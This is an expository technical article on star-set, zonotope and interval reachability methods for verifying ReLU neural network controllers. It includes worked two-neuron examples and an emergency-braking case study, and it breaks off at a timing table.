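# Star-set and zonotope reachability for ReLU neural network controllers

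## A neural network in a control loop, and the sets used to follow it

Reachability analysis checks a control system by computing with whole sets of states. A simulation follows one trajectory of a car or an aircraft from one starting point. A reachability program begins with every state the system might start in, computes a set that contains every state it could occupy a moment later, and repeats this up to a chosen time. If none of the sets includes a collision or another forbidden state, the modelled system cannot reach one within that time. The technique is older than its use on neural networks, but they have made it more pressing, because a network's commands come from hundreds or thousands of trained weights that no engineer can read like a control law. Much of the work on such controllers uses star sets and zonotopes, which describe a shape by a centre and a list of directions.

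Two MATLAB toolboxes implement many of these methods. NNV (Neural Network Verification) comes from VeriVITAL, a research group at Vanderbilt University. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) presented the tool, and *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which is still a MATLAB program, though a Python version is under way. CORA (Continuous Reachability Analyzer) comes from Matthias Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich. It handles many kinds of physical system, with or without a neural network, and its release page dates version v2026 to 14 October 2025 (CORA, 2025). NNV uses CORA when a system's equations of motion are nonlinear.

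### The loop

The physical system under control is the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers, for a car perhaps position, speed and acceleration, and in continuous time the state follows a differential equation

dx/dt = f(x, u),

where u is the control input. Once per control period a sampler reads the state, the network turns the reading into a value of u, and the plant receives that value unchanged until the next reading. Engineers call this sample-and-hold. With F for the network, tₖ for the k-th sampling time and h for the control period,

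u(t) = F(x(tₖ)) for tₖ ≤ t < tₖ + h.

A typical case is the adaptive cruise controller that Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026), which reports on a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. The network has five layers of 20 neurons. It takes the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and outputs an acceleration command. It runs every 0.1 seconds, or 50 times over the 5-second benchmark. Between runs, the car keeps applying the last command, whatever the car in front does.

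Some studies let the plant move in steps as well. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, work with the linear form

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k), u(k) = F(C x(k)),

where k counts control periods and the matrix C selects what the network receives.

The network is feedforward: numbers pass from one layer to the next and never back. Layer l multiplies its input by a weight matrix Wₗ, adds a bias vector bₗ, and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, to every entry of the result:

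yₗ = ReLU(Wₗ yₗ₋₁ + bₗ), with ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The last layer of a controller often omits the ReLU so that commands can be negative. A ReLU neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, so the network is a single affine map (a matrix product plus a constant vector) on any region of inputs where no neuron switches between the two. The number of these regions makes the analysis difficult.

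### The safety question

The reachable set of a network contains every output that some input in a given set I produces. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, define it one layer at a time:

R₁ = { ReLU(W₁x + b₁) : x ∈ I }, and then Rₗ = { ReLU(Wₗy + bₗ) : y ∈ Rₗ₋₁ }.

The reachable set of the closed loop at time t contains every state the plant can be in at t, from any allowed initial state and under any allowed disturbance. The bounded-time safety question is whether, for a given set X₀ of initial states and a given number of steps K, x(k) is safe for every x(0) in X₀ and every k from 0 to K. A proof that covers 5 seconds does not show that the system is safe after that.

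In continuous time, the states between samples matter too, since two cars can collide halfway through a control period. In *Manual v2026*, Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues therefore distinguish the reachable set at a point in time from the reachable set over a time interval, which is the union of the sets at every moment in the interval. CORA users can also choose a time step for the set computation that differs from the control period. Some benchmarks require the system to reach a target instead of avoiding unsafe states. In one, a simple car model must enter a small target box within 10 seconds. To prove that it does, it is enough to show that the entire reachable set lies inside the box at one moment during those 10 seconds.

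Much research checks a neural network by itself, against a specification that limits its outputs for a given set of inputs. For example, an image classifier may have to keep its label when every pixel changes a little. The network is safe if its output set contains no forbidden outputs. Sasaki and colleagues call such specifications open-loop and point to a separate competition for them, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) records that NNV also takes part. For a cruise controller, an open-loop specification would establish little about safety. Hard braking is right at one distance and needless at another, and the safety requirement concerns the distance between the cars, which depends on all the commands so far.

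The loop also feeds errors back, because an enlarged set of states produces an enlarged set of control inputs, which enlarges the next set of states. The error can grow quickly even in one dimension. Suppose the plant is x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u(k) and the network computes u = −x with two ReLU neurons, as ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x). Every step halves the state, so from X₀ = [−1, 1] the true reachable set after ten steps is about [−0.001, 0.001]. Suppose a program computes the control set correctly, again as [−1, 1], but then combines it with the state set as if any state could occur with any control input. It gets [−1.5, 1.5] after one step and about [−58, 58] after ten, so the stable system appears unstable.

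The dependency is the link between a state and the control input computed from it. Tran and colleagues preserve this link by describing the state and the input with the same variable weights. In the example, x = α and u = −α with α between −1 and 1, so the next state is α − 0.5α = 0.5α, and the set shrinks as it should.

### Simulation and proof

Simulation can find faults in a controller but cannot show that there are none. In the cruise-control benchmark, the initial positions and speeds of the two cars vary over small ranges. Testing 100 values of each of these four quantities takes 100 million runs and still leaves gaps between the grid points. The network can behave differently in those gaps because each ReLU either passes or blocks its input, so a network with 100 ReLU neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of passing and blocking. Far fewer occur in practice, but the network can still control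 the car badly under a pattern that holds only in a thin region of states, and the samples may all miss that region.

Even a simulated crash should be interpreted with some care, because a numerical integrator only approximates the solution of a differential equation. When CORA's developers find a random simulation that breaks a competition specification, they repeat it with reachability analysis before counting it as a violation.

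A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe. An exact method computes the reachable set itself. It is also complete, meaning that with enough time it will either verify the property (prove it) or falsify it (find a violation). NNV can compute exact sets for a ReLU network and, when the plant is linear and discrete-time, for the whole loop. Althoff and colleagues note that nobody can compute exact reachable sets for most classes of system, and CORA mainly computes over-approximations, which contain the true reachable set and may be larger.

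An over-approximation is enough to prove safety. If the larger set stays clear of the unsafe states, so does the true set inside it. If the larger set touches them, the true set may or may not reach them, so the verdict is unknown. NNV then searches for a real violation by random simulation, using 1,000 runs in the cruise-control study by Tran and colleagues, and changes the verdict to falsified if it finds one. An unknown verdict can result from the analyst's choices as much as from the controller. According to CORA's manual, poor settings can produce an unacceptably large set where better settings would give a reasonable one.

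Tumlin and colleagues compared exact and over-approximate star methods on 50 queries about reinforcement-learning networks in isolation, with a limit of 900 seconds per query. The exact method verified 32 queries, found violations in 15, ran out of time on two and left one unknown, taking 5.36 seconds per query on average. The over-approximate method also verified 32, found violations in 14 and left four unknown, averaging 0.14 seconds. The faster method resolved only one fewer query on these networks, but the difference may not stay this small in a control loop, where each period starts from a set that includes the over-approximation error of the previous one.

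NNV3 also offers a mode that is not sound in this sense. It samples the network's outputs and builds a set with a statistical guarantee. In the published test, there is at least 99.9% confidence that the set contains the output of a new random input with probability at least 99.9%. The set can still miss some outputs, possibly including unsafe ones.

### Intervals, polytopes, zonotopes and stars

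A program needs a finite description of each set, and the choice decides which steps are exact and which are cheap. An interval, in several dimensions, is a box with sides parallel to the axes:

{ x : aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i }.

A polytope is a bounded set that linear inequalities cut out,

{ x : Ax ≤ b },

or, equivalently, the convex hull of finitely many corner points. A zonotope has a centre c and generators g₁, …, gₚ, each with a weight that is free between −1 and 1:

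{ c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ : −1 ≤ βⱼ ≤ 1 for every j }.

A star set, or star, has a centre c and basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ, and its weights obey a system of linear inequalities, the predicate:

{ c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Cα ≤ d }.

A reachability computation mainly uses four set operations. An affine map is the first step of every network layer and also describes a linear plant. Intersection with a half-space (all points on one side of a plane) separates the states where a neuron passes its input from those where it outputs zero, and also tests whether a set meets an unsafe region. The Minkowski sum of two sets, { s + t : s ∈ S, t ∈ T }, adds an independent disturbance to a state. Upper and lower bounds on each coordinate show which neurons can switch. The table gives the general case, where a linear program means maximising or minimising a linear expression under linear inequalities.

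| Set | Affine map | Intersection with a half-space | Minkowski sum | Bounds on a coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | Enclosing box, usually too large | Enclosing box; exact if the cut is parallel to an axis | Exact: add the bounds | Already stored |
| Polytope (as inequalities) | Exact but costly | Exact: one more inequality | Exact but costly | Two linear programs |
| Zonotope | Exact: map centre and generators | Enclosing zonotope, usually too large | Exact: add centres, join the generator lists | Exact, by a short formula |
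| Star | Exact: map centre and basis vectors | Exact: one more inequality in the predicate | Exact: add centres, join basis vectors and predicates | Two linear programs |

Let c be a star's centre and V the matrix whose columns are its basis vectors. The affine map Wx + b changes the centre to Wc + b and the basis to WV, and leaves the predicate unchanged. Intersection with the half-space Hx ≤ g keeps the centre and basis and adds the inequality HVα ≤ g − Hc to the predicate. Polytopes in inequality form have no similarly simple rule for affine maps, so programs that use them keep converting between inequalities and corner points. Tran and colleagues give this as a main reason why NNV's older polyhedron method scales badly.

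A two-dimensional example shows how intervals, zonotopes and stars differ. The map x₁ = α₁ + α₂, x₂ = α₁ − α₂ sends the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1 to a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), and area 8. A zonotope with generators (1, 1) and (1, −1) represents the diamond exactly. An interval method must cover it with the box from −2 to 2 in both coordinates, which has area 16, so it doubles the area after a single affine map. Restricting the diamond to x₁ ≥ 0 leaves a triangle. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre and no triangle is, so a zonotope method must cover the triangle with a larger set. A star represents the triangle exactly by adding the inequality −α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 to its predicate.

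Every zonotope is a star, one whose predicate is a box. Use the generators as basis vectors and write the condition −1 ≤ αⱼ ≤ 1 as the two inequalities αⱼ ≤ 1 and −αⱼ ≤ 1. With p generators this gives 2p inequalities:

C = [ I ; −I ], d = (1, 1, …, 1),

where I is the p-by-p identity matrix and the semicolon stacks one matrix on the other. The diamond above is a star of this kind. The cut at x₁ = 0 adds a fifth inequality that ties α₁ to α₂, the predicate stops being a box, and the set stops being a zonotope. Every polytope is a star too. Put the centre at the origin, take the coordinate directions as basis vectors, and use the polytope's own inequalities as the predicate. Stars can thus describe exactly the same shapes as polytopes, as long as the predicate keeps the set bounded. Their advantage is in the cost of the affine map.

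Bounds take more computation to find for a star than for a zonotope. In a zonotope, coordinate i ranges over cᵢ plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the generators' i-th entries, which a program can compute in one pass through the generators. A star needs two linear programs per coordinate. NNV avoids some of these programs by first making a rough estimate from the separate range of each weight. In the triangle example, each weight alone can take any value from −1 to 1, so the estimate for x₁ is [−2, 2], while the linear programs give [0, 2]. If the rough range stays on one side of zero, the neuron cannot switch between active and inactive, so NNV can skip the linear programs.

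Each Minkowski sum adds generators to a zonotope. If a disturbance adds four generators in each of 50 steps, the final zonotope has 200 more generators than the initial one. CORA can replace a zonotope with one that has fewer generators and encloses the original, but the replacement is usually larger. The CORA manual also describes polynomial zonotopes, which multiply weights together and can take curved, non-convex shapes.

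When a ReLU neuron's input can be negative or positive over the current set, a star can represent the neuron's output exactly by splitting into two stars, one for each sign. Zonotope methods avoid the split by enclosing both cases in a single larger zonotope.

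## A two-neuron network worked by hand

A network with two neurons is small enough to follow a set through it on paper. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and let the network compute

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, u = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂),

where u is the control input for the plant. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, use the same two neurons as the first layer of a larger example.

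Both z₁ and z₂ range over [−2, 2]. A ReLU neuron is unstable when its input takes both negative and positive values over the current set, so both neurons here are unstable. The pair (z₁, z₂) fills the diamond from the comparison of set types above, so the two values cannot both be large. For example, if z₁ is 2, then z₂ is 0.

For a network this small, algebra gives the true answer. Each ReLU is the larger of zero and its input, so the sum is the largest of four expressions:

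u = max(0, 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂).

Its range is [0, 2], and it equals 2 whenever x₁ = 1. Each method below should return a range that contains this one.

### Splitting the star exactly

The exact method of Tran and colleagues processes a layer one neuron at a time. It starts with the diamond, written as a star centred at the origin with basis vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) and weights α₁ and α₂ between −1 and 1. In this example the weights are the inputs, so α₁ = x₁ and α₂ = x₂.

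For the first neuron, the program cuts the diamond along z₁ = 0. The part with z₁ ≥ 0 is the triangle from the earlier comparison, with the extra inequality −α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0. ReLU does not move these points, so nothing else changes. The part with z₁ < 0 gains the inequality α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0. (Including the boundary in both parts does no harm, because ReLU(0) is 0 either way.) The neuron outputs zero on this second part, so the program multiplies the centre and basis by

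M = [ 0 0 ; 0 1 ],

which sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves the second alone. The basis vectors become (0, 1) and (0, −1). The predicate keeps the inequality α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0 even though z₁ no longer appears in the star. Without it, the star would also cover inputs that belong to the other half.

The second neuron's input still ranges over [−2, 2] in both stars, so the program also cuts each star along z₂ = 0, producing four stars. In the table, y₁ and y₂ are the outputs of the two neurons.

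| Signs | Inequalities added | (y₁, y₂) | u | Range of u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 | (α₁ + α₂, α₁ − α₂) | 2α₁ | [0, 2] |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 | (α₁ + α₂, 0) | α₁ + α₂ | [0, 2] |
| z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 | (0, α₁ − α₂) | α₁ − α₂ | [0, 2] |
| z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The last layer only adds y₁ and y₂, which is an affine map. Two linear programs per star then give the range of u over that star, and the union of the four ranges is [0, 2], which is correct.

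In the plane of y₁ and y₂, the first star is a filled triangle. The second and third stars are two of its sides and the fourth is a corner, so the first star contains every output. A control loop still needs the other three because they pair the commands with different states, and the next state depends on both. The command is 0 at x = (−1, 0) and 2 at x = (1, 0).

The weights still represent the inputs in the output stars, so the stars also show which inputs cause a violation. Suppose the specification requires u ≤ 1.5. Adding the inequality u > 1.5 to each predicate leaves three non-empty stars. Their weights describe every input that violates the specification. These are the points where 2x₁ or x₁ + |x₂| exceeds 1.5, and they cover about 14% of the input square. Tran and colleagues call this set the complete counter input set.

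With N unstable neurons, the method can produce 2ᴺ stars, and checking a specification can then take 2ᴺ feasibility problems. The method often produces fewer stars because some sign patterns cannot occur. For example, if the second neuron received z₁ + 1 instead of z₂, it would always be active where z₁ ≥ 0, so that half would not split and the method would end with three stars. The aircraft collision case covers how many splits a real network causes.

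A neuron splits the star only if it is unstable. If the first neuron had a bias of 3, so that z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 3, its input would range over [1, 5]. The neuron would always be active, and the star would pass through it unchanged. Only the second neuron would split the star, leaving two stars and a range of [1, 5] for u. With a bias of −3, the first neuron would always be inactive, and the algorithm would apply M to the whole star without splitting it. The algorithm bounds every neuron's input before processing a layer to identify these cases.

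An older exact method, from *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017), lacks this shortcut. It takes all n neurons of a layer together and builds one polytope for each of their 2ⁿ sign patterns. For the two-neuron layer, this gives the same four cases.

### One triangle for each neuron

To avoid splitting, a program can replace each unstable neuron by a convex region that contains its behaviour. Let L and U be lower and upper bounds on the neuron's input z, with L < 0 < U. The graph of y = ReLU(z) then consists of two line segments, from (L, 0) to (0, 0) and from there to (U, U). The smallest convex region around them is the triangle with those three corners. Its sides are the inequalities

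y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L).

The third inequality comes from the straight line through (L, 0) and (U, U). Both neurons in the example have L = −2 and U = 2, so the inequality is y ≤ 0.5z + 1.

A star can store the triangle directly. The program gives y a new weight of its own and adds the three inequalities to the predicate. With α₃ for y₁ and α₄ for y₂, the predicate grows from four inequalities to ten:

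α₃ ≥ 0, α₃ ≥ α₁ + α₂, α₃ ≤ 0.5(α₁ + α₂) + 1,

α₄ ≥ 0, α₄ ≥ α₁ − α₂, α₄ ≤ 0.5(α₁ − α₂) + 1,

together with the original limits on α₁ and α₂. Adding the two upper bounds gives u = α₃ + α₄ ≤ α₁ + 2, which is at most 3. A linear program finds that the star does reach 3, and that the minimum is 0. The computed range is therefore [0, 3], from one star instead of four.

The extra unit comes from handling the neurons separately. At x = (1, 0) both neurons receive 1 and output 1, but each triangle allows an output of up to 1.5. No convex region for a single neuron can do better over [−2, 2]. A joint inequality for both neurons can, as Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, point out with this same diamond. They add

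2y₁ + 2y₂ − z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2.

Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, this means u ≤ 1 + x₁, which brings the upper bound on u back to 2. The inequality holds because 0, 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are all at most 1 + x₁.

The gain can be enormous on larger networks. In a digit-recognition network with nine layers of 200 neurons, the box around the outputs had a volume of about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with separate triangles, 5.1 × 10⁷ with neurons in pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with neurons in threes. However, a group of k neurons requires the convex hull of up to 2ᵏ sets, so the groups have to stay small.

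Other variants need less computation than the full triangle. DeepPoly (Singh et al., 2019) keeps only one of the triangle's two lower sides, because keeping both could make the number of constraints grow rapidly in later layers. It still gets [0, 3] for the two-neuron network. NNV has a relaxed star method with an adjustable parameter. According to *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), setting the parameter to zero gives the ordinary triangle method, and the relaxed set always contains the triangle method's set.

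A method can also treat some neurons exactly and relax the rest. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) ranks neurons by the area of their triangles and treats those with the largest areas exactly. In the two-neuron network, both triangles have area 2, and treating only one neuron exactly would not improve the upper bound on u. If the first neuron is exact, it outputs 2 at x = (1, 1), the relaxed second neuron can output anything from 0 to 1, and the bound stays at 3.

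### A sloping band for zonotopes

A zonotope's projection onto any plane is symmetric about its centre, so it cannot be a triangle in the plane of z and y. DeepZ, the tool Singh, Gehr and colleagues present in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, instead encloses the ReLU graph in a parallelogram with two vertical sides and two of slope λ.

The best slope follows from a short calculation. For λ between 0 and 1, consider the gap ReLU(z) − λz. It falls from −λL at z = L to 0 at z = 0, then rises to (1 − λ)U at z = U. The band must be as tall as the larger of the two end values. Raising λ increases the first and reduces the second, so the band is lowest when they are equal, which happens at

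λ = U/(U − L).

The neuron's output then has the form

y = λz + μ + μβ, with μ = −UL/(2(U − L)) and β between −1 and 1,

where β is the weight of one new generator. Singh and colleagues prove that this parallelogram has the smallest area of any zonotope enclosure that changes only the output y.

In the example λ and μ are both 0.5. The two neurons become

y₁ = 0.5z₁ + 0.5 + 0.5β₁, y₂ = 0.5z₂ + 0.5 + 0.5β₂,

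and their sum is

u = 1 + x₁ + 0.5β₁ + 0.5β₂.

The centre is 1 and the generator sizes add up to 2, so the range is [−1, 3]. The upper bound matches the triangle method's. The lower bound is worse because the lower side of the band is the line y = 0.5z, which is below zero for negative z. At x = (−1, 0) both neurons output 0, but the zonotope allows −0.5 from each. If u were a throttle command, the analysis would have to include negative throttle values that the network never outputs.

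Plain intervals, which do not use a slope, bound each neuron's output by [0, 2] and the sum by [0, 4]. An output of 4 would need z₁ = z₂ = 2 and therefore x₁ = 2, which is outside the input set. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that early control-loop analyses based on interval boxes often had large over-approximation errors.

For a single neuron over [−2, 2], the triangle has area 2, the parallelogram 4 and the box 8. Although the parallelogram is smaller than the box, it gives a better bound on u only from above, and the box gives the better lower bound. A program can run both methods and intersect the resulting ranges, which here gives [0, 3], the same range as the triangle. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) replaces the sloping line with a parabola, which is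 the method used in the oscillating-cart case.

### Why the results can be trusted

Each step of the exact method keeps every reachable point and adds no unreachable ones. An affine map turns a star into a new star containing exactly the images of the old star's points. At a ReLU neuron, the method splits the star into a part with z ≥ 0 and a part with z ≤ 0, which together cover the whole star. ReLU is the identity on the first part and multiplication by M on the second. Every true output therefore lies in one of the two new stars, and every point of the new stars is the output of some point in the old one. Repeating the argument for each neuron and each layer shows that the final union equals the reachable set.

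The over-approximate methods need only the first half of that argument, that the computed set includes the true output for every input in the initial set. With the triangle method, setting each new weight to the neuron's true output satisfies all three inequalities, so the star contains that output. With a zonotope, the gap between ReLU(z) and λz lies between 0 and 2μ, so some β between −1 and 1 reproduces the true output. With intervals, the true output lies between the two bounds by construction. Each layer then starts from a set that contains all the true values, so the same argument applies again.

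The argument requires L and U to be valid bounds. Bounds that are too wide only enlarge the triangle or the band, but a bound that is too narrow makes the proof invalid. For example, if a solver wrongly returned U = 1 for the first neuron, the upper side of the triangle would exclude the true output 2 at x = (1, 1).

Rounding can cause the same trouble. With L = −1 and U = 2 the slope is 2/3, which a computer cannot store exactly in binary. DeepZ handles this by storing each coefficient as a small interval, with the lower end rounded down and the upper end rounded up.

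### Precision and cost in a control loop

Analyzing a control loop requires the dependency between x₁ and u as well as the range of u. Suppose the plant's next value of x₁ is x₁ − 0.5u, whose true range is [−1, 0]. The table shows what each method computes for this range when it keeps as much of the dependency as its set can represent.

| Method | Range of u | Range of x₁ − 0.5u | Sets | Weights per set | How it finds bounds |
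|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact stars | [0, 2] | [−1, 0] | 4 | 2 | Linear programs |
| Triangle star | [0, 3] | [−1.5, 0] | 1 | 4 | Linear programs |
| Zonotope | [−1, 3] | [−1.5, 0.5] | 1 | 4 | Sums of absolute values |
| Intervals | [0, 4] | [−3, 1] | 1 | None | Adding bounds |

The zonotope does fairly well because x₁ appears in its formula for u and partly cancels when the plant subtracts 0.5u. A program that computes the exact range of u, [0, 2], but drops the dependence on x₁ gets [−2, 1] for the next value, which is wider than the zonotope's range. In this example, keeping the dependence tightens the result more than computing the range of u exactly.

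If safety required u ≤ 2.5, only the exact method would verify it, and the other three would return unknown. If the limit were 3.5, the triangle and the zonotope would also verify it. The methods' output ranges are closer when fewer neurons are unstable. With the bias of 3 on the first neuron, the true range is [1, 5], the triangle and the zonotope both give [1, 6], and intervals give [1, 7].

In the exact method, each star keeps the same number of weights, but there may be exponentially many stars. The triangle method keeps one star and adds one weight and three inequalities for each unstable neuron, so the linear programs get larger as the set moves through the network. A zonotope gains one generator for each unstable neuron, and the work per neuron grows only linearly with the number of generators. DeepZ, which uses zonotopes, analysed an image classifier with 88,500 hidden neurons, trained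 for robustness, in an average of 133 seconds per image. For 97% of the test images, it proved that changes of up to 0.1 in every pixel could not alter the label.

*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) gives more recent timings on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. For one input set, NNV averaged 5.9 seconds per network and CORA 0.16 seconds. These times are for entire software tools, so they reflect more than the difference between solving linear programs and performing matrix operations.

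### Other piecewise-linear activations

Cutting at the bends and enclosing the graph also work for any other piecewise linear activation function. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023) give the rules for several such functions in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* and implement them in HyPro, an open-source C++ library for computing with sets.

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small factor γ instead of setting them to zero, so y = max(γz, z). The exact method still makes two stars, but on the negative one it scales the coordinate by γ. The triangle's sides become

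y ≥ γz, y ≥ z, y ≤ ((U − γL)z + UL(γ − 1))/(U − L).

With γ = 0.1 in the two-neuron network, the upper side is y ≤ 0.55z + 0.9. The true range of u is [−0.2, 2], and the triangle method gives [−0.2, 2.9].

Hard tanh passes its input on between two limits and clips it outside them, like a motor command with a maximum force. The exact method cuts the star into up to three parts and fixes the clipped coordinate at the lower or upper limit in the outer two. If both neurons of the example clipped at −1 and 1, there would be nine combinations of parts. Only five can occur, because |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2 rules out both inputs lying beyond a limit at once. The over-approximate method encloses the graph in a triangle when only one bend lies between L and U. When both do, it needs four inequalities, which in the example are

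y ≥ −1, y ≤ 1, y ≤ (2z + 1)/3, y ≥ (2z − 1)/3.

Hard sigmoid also has two flat ends and a straight middle, so the exact method again makes up to three stars.

A step function jumps from one value to another. For a jump from 0 to 1 at z = 0, the exact method cuts the star there and gives each part a constant output. The convex enclosure has the sides

y ≥ 0, y ≤ 1, y ≤ 1 − z/L, y ≥ z/U.

Antal and colleagues used this function to check a thermostat network that should keep a room between 17 and 23 °C. Its inputs are the temperature and whether the heater is on, and it has two hidden layers of ten neurons. The specification required the network to switch off a running heater when the temperature is between 22 and 23 °C. The exact method found two stars in which the heater stayed on, so the network violates the specification. The researchers used those stars to construct the complete set of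 inputs that cause the fault.

Their larger tests show how much precision the over-approximation can lose. They checked two properties on each of eight networks that control a hovering drone. The exact method verified nine of the 16 cases, found three unsafe and ran past the 48-hour limit on four. The over-approximate method finished every case in under 90 seconds but verified none of them. On the reinforcement-learning networks that Tumlin and colleagues tested, the two star methods verified the same number of queries, so the loss depends heavily on the network and the property.

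Antal and colleagues tested a sonar classifier that distinguishes rocks from metal cylinders. With input changes of up to 0.01, the exact method verified two of four cases and the over-approximate method verified one. For the case where they differed, the exact method took 34 seconds and the over-approximate method took 0.4 seconds.

Running time also depends on the implementation. On the ACAS Xu property with the input set used for the NNV and CORA timings above, HyPro averaged 2,293 seconds per network with its over-approximate method and 35,245 seconds with its exact method. The computers differed, and the settings may have too, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain why HyPro's faster method took several hundred times as long as NNV.

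Antal and colleagues also extend the rules in theory to inputs with no upper or lower bound, but their program does not support such sets. The exact method needs no change, because a star can be cut at a bend even if it is unbounded. The over-approximate method needs a new upper side. For leaky ReLU, this is y ≤ z + L(γ − 1) when z has no upper bound, and y ≤ γz + U(1 − γ) when z has no lower bound. If z has neither bound, the enclosure has no upper side. Zonotopes cannot represent unbounded sets, because their weights always stay between −1 and 1.

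## Emergency braking: exact stars with a linear plant

A car drives at about 90 km/h towards a stopped vehicle. When its sensors detect the vehicle, about 100 m ahead, a neural network takes over the brakes. Tran and colleagues trained such a network and checked it with star sets in NNV. Their car model is linear and discrete-time, so a program can compute the behaviour of the whole loop exactly, without the enclosures that the triangle and zonotope methods need.

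### The car, the brake and the safety requirement

The controller has two inputs, the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. It has hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU neurons and one output, a braking command that the last neuron clips to between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with a reward that penalised collisions and stopping more than 5 m short of the obstacle. Each of the 1,000 training runs started about 100 m from the obstacle at between 90 and 100 km/h. In one run with the trained network, the car started 97.3 m from the obstacle at 25.55 m/s and stopped 1.88 m from it after 8.53 seconds (128 steps).

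The plant is

d(k+1) = d(k) − v(k)/15, v(k+1) = v(k) + u(k)/15,

where u is the acceleration and each step lasts 1/15 of a second. In the matrix form x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k), with x = (d, v), this means

A = [ 1 −1/15 ; 0 1 ], B = [ 0 ; 1/15 ].

The controller outputs a braking command, but the plant takes an acceleration as input, and the conversion depends on the speed. The researchers therefore trained a second network, with 80 neurons, to compute the acceleration from the command and the current speed.

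The safety requirement is that the time to collision always exceeds the time full braking needs to stop the car, which is roughly v/12.5 seconds. The time to collision is how long the car would take to reach the obstacle if it kept its present acceleration. At 25 m/s, full braking stops the car in 2 seconds and 25 m. A car that is not yet braking at that speed needs more than 50 m to meet the requirement, because it would cover 50 m in those 2 seconds.

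The time to collision is infinite if the car would stop short of the obstacle, so the program works with its inverse:

- v/d, if the acceleration a is zero;
- −a/(v − √(v² + 2ad)), if a is not zero and v² + 2ad ≥ 0;
- 0, if v² + 2ad < 0, when the car would stop in time.

The car meets the requirement if this value stays below 12.5/v. The formula is nonlinear, so the unsafe region is not a half-space and a linear program cannot test it directly. The researchers instead took the ranges of d, v and a from each reachable set and bounded the inverse over those ranges. The inverse is largest at the shortest distance, the highest speed and the weakest braking.

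### One set of weights for the state and the command

In the earlier one-dimensional example, using the same weight for the state and the command gave the exact next range, [−0.5, 0.5] instead of [−1.5, 1.5]. The same calculation works for a ReLU network and a plant of any dimension. Let the state star have centre c, basis matrix V and predicate P. The network splits it at unstable neurons, as in the two-neuron example, and returns several control stars. Control star j has centre c′ⱼ, basis V′ⱼ and predicate P′ⱼ, and its weights are those of the state star. P′ⱼ consists of P and the inequalities from the splits, so it also selects exactly those states that lead to the commands in star j. The corresponding next states form a star with

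centre Ac + Bc′ⱼ, basis AV + BV′ⱼ, predicate P′ⱼ.

The union of these stars is the exact set of next states. The program needs no Minkowski sum, and the number of weights stays the same.

In the study's main test, the initial distance is between 97 and 97.5 m and the initial speed between 25.2 and 25.5 m/s. As a star, this is

d = 97.25 + 0.25α₁, v = 25.35 + 0.15α₂,

with both weights between −1 and 1. After one step the distance is 95.56 + 0.25α₁ − 0.01α₂. To see the effect on the speed, suppose that the two networks together compute u = −3 − 1.5α₂, so that faster cars brake harder. (These coefficients are invented.) The next speed is 25.15 + 0.05α₂, so its range is a third as wide as before. A program that combined every speed with every acceleration would get 25.15 ± 0.25, and the range would widen even though the controller is narrowing it.

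A program can also lose the dependency at the braking system's second network, which takes both the braking command and the speed as inputs. A star expresses both in the same weights, so the program can stack them to get the exact set of pairs. The older polyhedron and interval methods combine the set of commands with the set of speeds as if any command could occur with any speed. Tran and colleagues found that after only two steps, these methods gave sets too large to be useful.

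### Keeping every star or enclosing them in a box

At each step, the algorithm passes each current state star through the two networks, splits it where necessary, and builds one next-state star for every control star. The exact scheme keeps all these stars for the next step. The approximate scheme encloses them in their interval hull, the smallest axis-aligned box around them, and continues with that box as a single star. To find the box, it solves two linear programs per state variable for each star. Both schemes treat the networks exactly, so the box is the only source of over-approximation.

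| Steps | Driving time (s) | Exact scheme (s) | Approximate scheme (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 12.47 | 10.07 |
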